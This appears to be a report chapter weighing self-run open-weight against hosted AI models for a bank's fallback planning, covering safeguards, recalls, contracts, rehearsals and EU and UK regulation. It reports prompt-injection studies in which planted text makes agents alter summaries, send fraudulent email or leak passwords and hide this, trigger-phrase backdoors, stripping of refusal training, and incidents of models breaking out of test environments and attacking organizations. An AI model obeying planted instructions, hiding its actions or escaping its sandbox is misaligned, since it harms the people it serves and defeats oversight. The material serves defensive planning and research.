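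An organization that worries about a ban on Chinese weights could use Ergo or Mistral Large 4 instead. At 4 bits, Large 4's trillion parameters would need about 500 GB, so the eight accelerators that hold K2.6 should hold it too. The bank could test one of these two models on its loan agreements now and keep the weights on its own disks. Storing the weights costs almost nothing compared with running the model.

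## The safety costs of self-run weights

An organization that runs its own model takes over safety work that a provider does for all its customers. If it does that work badly, it harms itself, and it also harms other people because published weights stay in circulation no matter what problems people later find in them.

### What surrounds a hosted model

Safety classifiers check the bank's requests to Claude Fable 5 and the model's answers. Anthropic has published a list of what its hacking classifiers should block. It includes requests to write ransomware or sabotage a power grid, whoever asks. It also includes some legitimate security work, such as breaking into a system with its owner's permission, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who has that permission. Customers can still fix insecure code and analyze logs, though false alarms sometimes block this work. Anthropic also trains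 the model to refuse harmful requests, controls who gets access, and checks usage afterwards.

| Protection | Hosted model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Part of the model | Part of the model, but people with the weights can remove it |
| Safety classifiers | The provider runs them on every request | None, unless the operator adds its own |
| Misuse monitoring | The provider can compare activity across customers | The operator sees only its own users |
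| Account bans | The provider can shut out a user altogether | The operator can shut out its own users, who can download the weights elsewhere |
| Repairs | One change reaches every customer | Each operator has to find and install the repair |
| Recall | The provider can withdraw the model from everyone | The operator can delete only its own copy |

An organization that runs its own model cannot monitor for misuse across many customers, as a provider can. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the attackers convinced Claude that it was doing defensive security testing and then had it do 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Each victim could see only the attack on its own network, while Anthropic could see the attackers' account. If the attackers had run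 an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider could have noticed.

The bank may not need all these protections, because its loan reviewers are known employees with little reason to ask for ransomware. A public chatbot is more exposed, since strangers will try to make it misbehave, and matching a provider's protection for it would be hard. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, while the self-run cluster in the earlier example had four engineers for everything.

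Protections can also differ between hosts of the same weights. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on another company's service, which ran the official weights without one. A customer that switched hosts to save money could lose the filter while still using a model with the same name.

### A repair that reached every customer

The June 2026 order shows the safety benefits of central control as well as its drawbacks for customers. The new classifier that Anthropic trained while Fable 5 was offline reached every returning customer at once on 1 July. Customers did not have to install it and could not decline it. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic later used the same control to loosen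 a safeguard, updating its biology classifier so that fewer harmless requests would trigger it.

The bank lost Fable 5 because the model ran on machines that Anthropic controls, and any attacker using it lost access for the same reason. A provider that could not cut off the bank would also be unable to take a dangerous model away from anyone else.

The June recall probably didn't prevent much harm, though. According to Anthropic, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could do everything that Amazon had reported, and no government could have withdrawn it. The order also took a tool away from people defending networks, according to experts who asked the government to lift it (The Independent, *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban*, 2026). A recall does the most good when the withdrawn model can do something dangerous that no model still available can do.

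Central control also lets a provider change a model without telling anyone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it changed how the model handled some AI research requests and did not tell the affected users, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Two days later it replaced that change with a classifier like those it used for other risks. If the bank runs the model itself, it can be sure that its reviewers are using the model it tested.

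### Instructions hidden in documents

A borrower could hide a sentence in a loan agreement telling the model to leave a clause out of its summary. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in material that a model reads while working for someone else. If the model can send email or change records, a planted instruction can also make it act against the bank.

In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and leaked passwords. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in its announcement that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous", so it is worth looking for confirmation from researchers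 with less at stake.

Results from a public competition were more mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hid it from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than Claude and GPT models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, is closed. These rates probably overstate everyday risk, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that contestants hijacked every model at least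 once.

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, and the most useful one for the bank. It compares crude hijacks with instructions that leave most of an answer intact but insert an error, such as moving a meeting from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. In a loan summary, the equivalent would be a changed interest rate. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three attempts worked.

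| Model | Developer | Crude hijack in a document | Planted error in a document | Planted error in agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 0.3 | 9.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.4 | 19.2 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0.4 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 0.9 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1.1 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 15.5 | 51.3 | 43.4 |

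The agent column comes from one of two agent tests. On the other, K3 gave in on 16.4% of tasks, compared with 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank that moved its loan reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol to K3 would therefore lose little resistance to planted errors, while one that moved from Claude Opus 5 would see them succeed almost twice as often. The choice of model matters more here than whether its weights are public.

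Gong and colleagues tested every model in the table through its developer's own service, so the scores may reflect filters that a self-run copy would lack. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek but set it to low for the others, so small differences in score are unreliable.

Small models are much easier to fool. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters followed instructions planted in compliance documents in 84% to 90% of trials, compared with 56% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. The models differed in size and age as well as openness, so the gap can't be attributed to openness alone. Small models are also the ones an organization can most easily afford to run, so a firm that moves its document checks from a large hosted model to a small one on its own servers may make those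 checks far easier to deceive.

Training a model to resist these attacks helps only partly. Gong and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model that Meta trained for this. Crude hijacks worked on 3.2% of its document tasks, and planted errors worked on 36.7%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that organizations also need to limit what an agent can do. If the loan-review model has no way to send email, no sentence in a contract can make it email the bank's files to a stranger. The bank can set that limit on a hosted model or one it runs itself, and it would reduce the harm from any hijack the model fails to resist.

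### Flaws, theft and liability

A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then behave differently. Nobody can yet reliably detect this by inspecting the weights, which are billions of numbers. A bank could test the model on a thousand loan agreements and miss the behaviour because none contained the phrase. A closed model could have the same kind of flaw, and its customers could not examine the weights, but they would have a contract with a known company whose reputation depends on their trust.

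The more likely problem is an altered copy. Anyone can change an open-weight model and publish the result under a similar name, and Microsoft's joint industry letter of July 2026 acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace. The bank can protect itself by downloading from the developer's page and comparing the files' digital fingerprints with the published ones. A match would show that the bank has the developer's weights, but not that those weights are free of flaws.

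Some flaws in open-weight models are publicly known. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. This bias would hardly affect a summary of loan clauses but could distort a report on the political risk of lending in Taiwan. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and it advises operators to set explicit limits.

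If the bank runs a model that anyone can download, a thief would be more interested in the stored requests and answers than in the original weights. A version adapted using the bank's contracts would also be of more interest, since it might reproduce parts of them. A closed model installed on the bank's premises would be a more valuable target, because the provider has kept its weights from the public. An intruder could also use the bank's machines to run a capable model with no provider watching.

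Running the model in-house changes the bank's legal position only slightly. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, notes that under the EU's AI Act an organization using a high-risk system must assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. These duties apply wherever the model runs. The hosted contracts cap a provider's liability at about a year's fees. The MIT licence, which covers GLM-5.2, excludes the developer's liability altogether, so the bank would give up a small claim against the provider and have none against the developer.

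An organization that runs its own weights also loses the developer's repairs, which is a larger loss. If researchers found a sentence that reliably made K3 ignore its instructions, Moonshot could fix the copy on its own service but not the bank's. The bank would have to learn of the problem, install a new version or write its own filter, and then test its workflows again. The repair might come only in a later model with a stricter licence.

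### What published weights give an attacker

A closed model's developer can monitor use, ban accounts, improve its filters and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights gives up those options permanently. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still works for ordinary users, but people with the weights can often undo it easily. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that developers' safety practices differ widely and that no common standard determines when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiered release, with more openness for models that pass a rigorous risk assessment.

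The danger depends on what the published model can do. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights, AISI and CAISI published a joint two-part test of the model's hacking skills (CAISI 2026).

The first part, ExploitBench, is a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it to measure how far a model can get from a known flaw towards a working attack. The early steps include crashing the program, and the last is *arbitrary code execution*, making the target run the attacker's instructions. K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while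 the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

The second part was "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

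The test may overstate the danger of a real attack, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate path for attackers. One success in ten is also a rough measurement, consistent with a true rate between almost zero and about 45%. However, the test may understate the difference in risk between K3 and the American models, which ran without the safeguards that their customers would meet. K3's safeguards were in place and did not prevent it from attempting the attacks, so the bank would be wrong to assume that a capable model arrives with working protections.

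Attacks with open models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Open models have improved since July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's newer open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so about five months after the June order, anyone could download a model that hacks about as well as one the order covered.

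The strongest closed models have also improved. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest simulated network, but *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed it. AISI says the gap between open and closed models has broadly held at the four to seven months it measured in July. It treats that gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

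### Whether one more user adds to the danger

A useful way to judge whether the bank makes the world less safe by running K3 is to count only the *marginal risk*, the harm that would not have been possible without the bank's choice. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes this approach. If a jailbreak had let a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, the scale would rate the jailbreak as severe, because no other tool could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

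By that measure, the bank's download adds almost no danger. Attackers could get K3 before the bank did and can still get it if the bank deletes its copy. The bank would add to the danger only if it made something new available, for example by publishing a version with the safeguards removed or by offering the model to the public without a filter.

The stronger objection is that demand for open weights may encourage their release. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese developers give weights away to sell the services around them and profit from customers' dependence. If so, more users should lead to earlier and stronger releases. Suppose that adoption by 10,000 firms brought the next major open release forward by a month. Together, the firms would remove between a seventh and a quarter of the defenders' preparation time, though each firm's share of the month would be a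 little over four minutes.

That figure wrongly counts every firm equally. A developer may never learn that a bank is running its model in-house, but it does notice when a government publicly adopts the model or a cloud company pays for a licence to sell it. Renting K3 from a host may therefore encourage the next release more than running it in-house does.

Demand from abroad is also only one reason for these releases. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says open weights have been explicit Chinese state policy since July 2026, when President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI. Foreign users presumably help that policy, but one bank's decision will not change it. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese work.

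Some people think demand for open models slows AI development rather than speeding it up. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and used to advise the White House, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because free models discourage investment in stronger ones. The International Center for Law & Economics rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. If Ball is right, people who worry that AI is developing too fast would have a reason to welcome open models.

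Using a closed provider has side effects too. The bank's fees help pay for more capable models, and open developers have been matching those models' hacking skills within months. Closed providers have also lost control of their own models. DW reported that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken out of its testing environment and breached an organization's systems.

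So the harm to others is mainly a reason for developers and governments to be careful before weights are published, while someone can still stop the release. Afterwards a government could only ban people from using the model, and *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether anyone could implement such a ban. For a single firm that wants to run a model already in circulation, the risks to itself deserve much more weight than the harm to others.

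### The case for weights outside the providers' control

Supporters of open weights argue that running a model oneself also has safety benefits. An operator can record everything its model does, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. Dziemian and colleagues note that providers of frontier models typically do not show customers the raw reasoning. The full record could help the bank's investigators, since a hijacked agent may give no sign of the attack in its final answer. But the records are long, and few people would read them without software to flag suspicious parts.

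Another benefit of self-run weights is that the supplier never sees the organization's data, but this conflicts with misuse monitoring, because a provider can spot an attacker's requests only if its systems examine what customers send. AISI lists private hosting, with no data returned to the provider, among the real benefits of open weights. For example, if a bank with duties of confidentiality keeps its contracts from the supplier, the supplier cannot leak them or hand them to a foreign court.

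The joint letter of 24 July makes the fullest case for allowing open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argues against prohibiting them. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and study attacks, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

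Filters built to stop attackers can also stop the people defending against them, as Hugging Face found in July. Proprietary models refused to help its staff, and The Decoder credits open-weight models with helping to fend off the attack. One case does not show how often this happens.

Hosted providers could solve part of this problem without publishing weights. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* summarizes an August letter that says frontier companies should give defenders their most capable models for responding to major cyber incidents, along with funding and training. Defenders would then have stronger tools than any open model. But they would have to get approval during an emergency, and a government could withdraw the tools, as the June order did. An open model stored in advance would be weaker, but defenders could use it without permission.

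The argument about concentration has support beyond the letter. After Fable 5's launch, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows science and is bad for humanity. Wang argues more narrowly that providers should limit what models can do but not decide whether a particular business action goes ahead. A provider that refuses a bank's request has what Wang calls "authority without consequence", because the bank answers to its customers and regulators for the result. Wang's paper promotes a control system that Wang designed, so it is not a neutral comparison.

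Some signatories profit when customers run their own models, while Anthropic and OpenAI make money selling access to closed ones, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. OpenAI's signature is therefore a little surprising, and Anthropic is not on the list. Open weights also spread power less widely than the letter suggests, because many companies can run K3 but only a few can afford to train a model like it.

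Whether concentration is worse than losing the ability to recall a model depends partly on how long a recall keeps a dangerous capability out of reach. If open models keep matching closed ones within four to seven months, withdrawing a hosted model gives defenders a few months to repair their systems. That time helps if they use it, but in June some of the people who would have done the repairs also lost access to the model.

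## Choosing, contracting and testing a fallback

A fallback is worth paying for only if it works as soon as the main model becomes unavailable. To prepare one, the bank has to choose a substitute for each workflow, keep its prompts and tests in a form any model can use, and send requests through software that can change models. It also has to negotiate with its suppliers, store some model weights and rehearse the switch.

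### What counts as a fallback

Analysts who responded to the June order agreed that companies should not rely on a single model, but disagreed about what to add. Gartner's *First Take*, from a research firm that advises technology managers, told companies to pay for a minimum set of backups immediately and warned that an earlier model from the same provider is "rarely sufficient" for critical workflows.

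In June, though, an earlier model was often enough, since Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. An older model is also the cheapest fallback, because the bank's prompts already work on it. But it helps only when a cutoff targets particular models and leaves the older one available. Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply of three Claude models at once, and the Pentagon's ban covered everything Anthropic sells. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint recommended a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models.

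Forrester told companies to explore providers in other regions as backups, but called the instinct to switch to a non-US provider "understandable and wrong" because it swaps one government's control for another's. With a Chinese provider, American companies would also have to worry about the Chinese state getting their data.

Woodward and Rogoyski want organizations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, plus an open-weight model whose weights they hold locally, with enough hardware to run it. Their producer countries are, in practice, the United States and China. Taken literally, their advice would have the bank send loan agreements to a Chinese company's service, which is the exposure Forrester warns about. Woodward and Rogoyski address countries that have no frontier developer, while Forrester mainly addresses American companies.

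The bank can largely satisfy both by running Chinese weights on a host in its own country, because the developer then never sees the contracts. A July letter from the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, makes the same distinction. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepts stricter rules for models operated by companies in adversary countries, but not for published weights run on domestic machines, unless the developer keeps some control or access to data.

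The table shows which substitutes would remain available after four kinds of cut-off. It does not show how well they would do the work.

| Fallback | Order against one new model | Provider closes the account | US order covering all leading American hosted models | Ban on using Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Available | Lost | Available only if the order spares older models | Available |
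| Second American provider | Available | Available | Lost | Available |
| Chinese provider's own service | Available | Available | Available | Lost |
| Chinese weights on a host at home | Available | Available | Available | Lost |
| American or European weights held locally | Available | Available | Available | Available |

Only the option in the last row survives all four, but it probably means accepting somewhat lower quality, because the strongest open models have been Chinese. No single option suits every workflow.

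### Matching the fallback to the workflow

The bank has already graded its workflows by what happens after an hour, a day and a month without a model. The one-hour grades determine how quickly the fallback has to start, and the one-month grades determine how many kinds of cut-off it has to keep working through.

| Workflow | First fallback | If that fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | A second provider's model that already answers a tenth of the chats | Scripted answers and extra staff |
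| Loan review | Kimi K3 on a host in the bank's own country | Lawyers, starting with the largest loans |
| Reports on suspicious payments | A small open-weight model that runs all the time on the bank's machines | Investigators working overtime |
| Coding agents | The previous model from the same provider, then a second provider's | Engineers postpone projects |

The chatbot needs a substitute within minutes, so the second provider should already be serving real customers. Reports on suspicious payments have legal deadlines, which justify keeping a backup machine that is idle most of the time.

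The bank's security and legal teams should approve each substitute in advance. Otherwise the approval alone could take longer than the June shutdown.

### Portable prompts and a layer that can change models

The bank should keep its prompts in its own files, because it could lose any stored only in a provider's online console. Each prompt works best in two parts. One describes the task in plain language, including which clauses count as a departure from the standard terms. The other holds instructions for one model, such as a warning about a format it tends to get wrong. When the bank changes models, its engineers rewrite only the second part.

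The tests need to be just as portable. The bank's lawyers should write the answer key. If the bank uses the main model's past answers instead, it will mark a fallback wrong whenever the fallback finds a clause the main model missed. The bank also needs its own copies of agents' records and of any examples it has used to adapt a model.

A *routing layer* is software between the bank's applications and its model suppliers. The loan-review application asks it for "loan review" and never names a model. The layer then

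1. looks up which model currently does that job, with the matching prompt,
2. checks that the bank allows that supplier to receive this kind of data,
3. sends the request and checks that the answer is complete and in the right format,
4. counts errors, slow replies and suspiciously empty answers, and
5. switches to the fallback when the count passes a limit, and tells a person.

The fifth step matters because reviewers who aren't told about a switch can end up trusting a weaker model. The cloud outages showed that the layer also has to run outside the main supplier's cloud.

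Forrester warns that such a layer doesn't make models interchangeable, because a different model behaves differently and the surrounding workflow may need redesigning. Forrester also thinks providers may begin checking customers' citizenship. If they do, a layer that knew which users an order covered could move the Polish compliance team to a fallback and keep American staff on the main model. The bank's privacy, legal and personnel teams would first have to agree on who may see employees' nationality.

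Joanna Chen, the security chief at the password company Dashlane, told IT Brew that companies should know where their data and secrets go and should name a person accountable for what a system does. That person also needs the authority to have staff switch to the fallback at any hour, since the June order arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday.

### Terms worth asking for

Standard contracts let a provider end the contract with 30 days' notice or suspend service sooner, so the bank has to negotiate for better terms. Some protections have precedents, but others are harder to get.

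| Clause | What to ask for | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of termination | As many days as the bank needs to move, including after a change of owner | Good for large customers, since OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed 76 days |
| Transition period | Service at the same price and volume while the bank moves | Good for EU financial firms, whose regulators require it for critical work |
| Suspension for misuse | The provider suspends the offending user and leaves the rest of the account open | Fair, since OpenAI's 2025 terms took this approach |
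| Export-control event | Prompt warning where lawful, a cut-off limited to the users the order covers, a licence application and an alternative model | Uncertain |
| Refunds | Return of prepaid fees and release from minimum spending | Plausible because it costs little, though Anthropic's standard terms owe nothing for a suspension |

Notice is the most valuable of these. A workflow like the one in the loss formula loses $1.2 million over a 30-day cut-off, and 30 days' notice could prevent nearly all of that loss if the bank moves in time. A refund of 30 days' fees is worth far less, about $1,900 if the bank pays a host $23,000 a year to review its loans.

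No contract can make a provider keep serving a customer after a government forbids it. Forrester points out that the law may also bar the provider from warning its customers. Even Microsoft's clause for European governments only keeps open the option of going to court. A contract also can't force a provider to release a model that it or its government has decided to hold back.

When contracting with a software vendor, the bank needs to ask different questions, because the model provider sends notice to the vendor, not to the bank. Forrester suggests asking for an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models inside a product. The bank should also ask how the vendor chooses those models and how it will announce a change.

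### Storing weights, and where to run them

Woodward and Rogoyski prefer storing a model's weights on local disks to using a hosted open model, because a host can close its service as easily as any other provider. Renting machines to run that copy only when the bank needs it costs far less than keeping them running. Eight accelerators at $3 an hour cost about $210,000 a year if they run constantly, but about $17,000 for a 30-day cut-off. With one such cut-off every five years, renting on demand would average about $3,500 a year.

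The cheaper plan depends on finding eight accelerators to rent on the day the bank needs them, when other customers may be looking for the same machines. In October 2025, AWS customers could not start new servers for hours. The bank could therefore keep hardware running for the urgent suspicious-payment reports and plan to rent it for loan review, which can wait.

Uploading K3's 1.56 TB of weights would also take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about 20 minutes at ten gigabits per second. The bank should store a copy of the program that runs the model alongside the weights, and start the model from these copies once on a rented machine to confirm that it works.

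### One rehearsal in full

The bank could rehearse losing its loan-review model, with K3 as the fallback. The numbers below are examples, and another organization would use its own.

The test set has 300 agreements. The bank draws 200 at random from the last quarter, adds those for the 50 largest loans, and plants misleading instructions in 50 others. Lawyers mark every clause that departs from the standard terms. If each agreement has six such clauses, the random set contains 1,200.

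The main model finds 95% of the clauses, and the bank sets the fallback's pass mark at 92%. On a normal day of 400 agreements, a model at the pass mark would miss 192 clauses instead of 120. The bank has to decide whether its reviewers can catch the extra 72. Scores on 1,200 clauses are accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points, which is enough to tell 92% from 95%. With only 25 agreements (about 150 clauses), the margin would be nearly four points, and the test could pass a model that should fail. Clauses in the same agreement tend to be similarly hard or easy, so the real margins are somewhat wider.

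The bank allows no missed clauses in the agreements for the 50 largest loans. Even with a perfect score on these, the model could miss something in up to about 6% of such agreements, so lawyers would still read the largest ones in full during a real cut-off.

Then the bank rehearses the switch on live work:

| Time | What happens | The rehearsal fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5:30pm | An engineer cancels the main model's key without warning the reviewers | The fallback still depends on that key |
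| 5:35pm | The routing layer sends new requests to K3 | Requests keep going to the dead model, or reviewers get blank summaries |
| 6:30pm | The manager on call confirms the switch and tells the staff | Nobody answers |
| Monday, 9am | Reviewers start a normal day's 400 agreements | Summaries take longer than ten minutes |
| Monday, 5pm | Lawyers grade 40 of the day's summaries | The results are clearly worse than in the test set |
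| Tuesday, 9am | The bank switches back | Any agreement goes missing or gets reviewed twice |

These limits are generous because loan review can wait a day, whereas a chatbot would need to switch within minutes. Monday's load also tests capacity. At about 55,600 tokens per agreement, reviewing 400 agreements over eight hours takes about 46,000 tokens a minute on average, and more at busy times. If the bank's account with the host allows less, its reviewers will have to wait even though the model works.

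Some agents will be in the middle of a task at 5:30pm. One might read the agreement, update the bank's loan records and send the borrower a letter. It should save a record of each step on the bank's machines before starting the next, and give each letter and update a unique number so that repeating a step cannot send the same letter twice. When the main model becomes unavailable, K3 takes over with the full record, because passing on the full record worked better in coding tests than passing on only the edited files. A person approves any letter that was about to go out. On Tuesday, the main model restarts unfinished tasks from the beginning. This part of the test is passed only if there are no duplicate letters or half-updated records.

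K3 must also pass safety checks. If it fails as often as it did in the published tests (36%), about 18 of the 50 doctored agreements might mislead it, so the bank can compare the interest rate, amount and dates in each summary with its own loan records, which a borrower cannot edit. The rehearsal passes if every wrong figure reaches a lawyer with a warning. The engineers also confirm that the new host filters requests, that K3 can't use any tools that the main model lacked, and that it doesn't refuse harmless work, such as summarizing a loan agreement with an arms manufacturer.

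The bank should repeat the full test whenever a change could make the fallback unreliable. The host may retire that version of the model or tighten its licence, or someone may let the account's key expire. The bank may rewrite the main model's prompt but not the fallback's, start lending in a country whose contracts are not in the test set, or lose the only engineer who has done the switch. An upgrade to the main model also calls for a new test, because staff will give the new model harder work that the fallback has never attempted.

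Between rehearsals, the routing layer could send 30 test agreements to K3 every week. That would cost about $7 at Moonshot's prices. It would catch a sudden ten-point fall in quality, but not a two-point drift.

### Rules that already require an exit plan

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to be able to leave their technology suppliers without disrupting their business. Article 28(8) requires firms to identify alternatives and to document, test and periodically review their exit plans (reproduced in Springlex, 2022). Another regulation, quoted in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires an exit plan for each contract that covers unexpected termination. According to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), contracts must also include a transition period in which the provider keeps delivering the service.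 These detailed requirements apply to services that support critical or important functions.

DORA sets no single deadline for leaving a supplier, but an exit plan's timetable must fit the contract's termination terms. Moving the bank's forty workflows ten at a time would take 120 days, while the standard contract gives 30 days' notice. The bank therefore needs longer notice, more engineers or ready fallbacks for most of the workflows. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* describes legal teams finishing the contracts and leaving operations teams with an unrealistic timetable.

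Inspections suggest that many firms meet the requirement only on paper. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)* reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found generic, untested exit strategies. Orbiq offers the template as a remedy, so it has an interest in reporting such failures.

DORA also lets European authorities supervise critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable. One official said AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

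Designation would not stop a provider from cutting off the bank. The official text on EUR-Lex lets a designated supplier decline a recommendation if it explains why. Fines enforce requests for information, inspections and reports, but not recommendations. They can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily turnover for each day, for up to six months, which adds up to less than two days' revenue. Inspections outside the EU need the supplier's consent. Designation would also create another way to lose a model, because national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of a designated supplier.

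Britain has a similar regime for *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could hit many financial firms at once. The Treasury designated Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft from 13 July 2026, and added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. The regime imposes six fundamental rules on the suppliers, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*, and regulators oversee only particular services that matter to the whole financial system. Banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. If a British bank buys Claude through Amazon, the regime covers Amazon but not Claude's developer, and Amazon could not keep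 Fable 5 running in June.

The US government has a similar rule for itself. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, a week before the order against Anthropic. It requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system troops depend on without government approval. It gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying rules so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

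NSPM-11 names no model provider, though its terms resemble the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic. A contract can remove a provider's right to switch off a model, but the provider can still do so as long as the model runs on its machines. An agency would need the weights on hardware it controls to meet the memorandum's standard fully. The memorandum gives private customers no rights. A week after signing it, the government used its power over a provider to cut off everyone else.

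### What firms did after June 2026

Executives and consultants said attitudes had changed sharply. Wieczorek told IT Brew in July that clients were planning better than ever. The head of Applied Compute, which builds custom models for companies, said he was seeing more customers who did not want to be tied to one supplier, according to Digital Today's account of a CNBC report of 16 June. Both men sell services to worried companies. July's letter defending open weights did not commit its signatories to changing the models they used.

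In Menlo's surveys, however, the three largest closed providers' share of spending rose from 88% to 95% in the year to November 2026. Anthropic, whose models the government had switched off, gained the most. Usage may have shifted toward open-weight models more than spending did, but those models still handled only 19% of the tokens.

Companies hesitated over Fable 5, mostly for reasons other than the risk of losing access. More than two months after its release, it accounted for about 11% of spending in Ramp's data on 70,000 businesses, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic最强大模型Fable 5遇冷，企业用户转向更便宜AI产品*. Analysts and investors blamed its price and said older models could already handle most business tasks. A company that stays on an older model for those reasons is also less exposed to an order against the newest one.

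Start-ups rely on open weights much more. The Little Tech Association's letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the responding companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Most used American hosts or their own hardware. The association was lobbying against restrictions on open models, and the survey does not show how many companies switched because of the June order. Four days after the order, Digital Today reported that Chinese models were among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but that was too soon for the order to be the cause.
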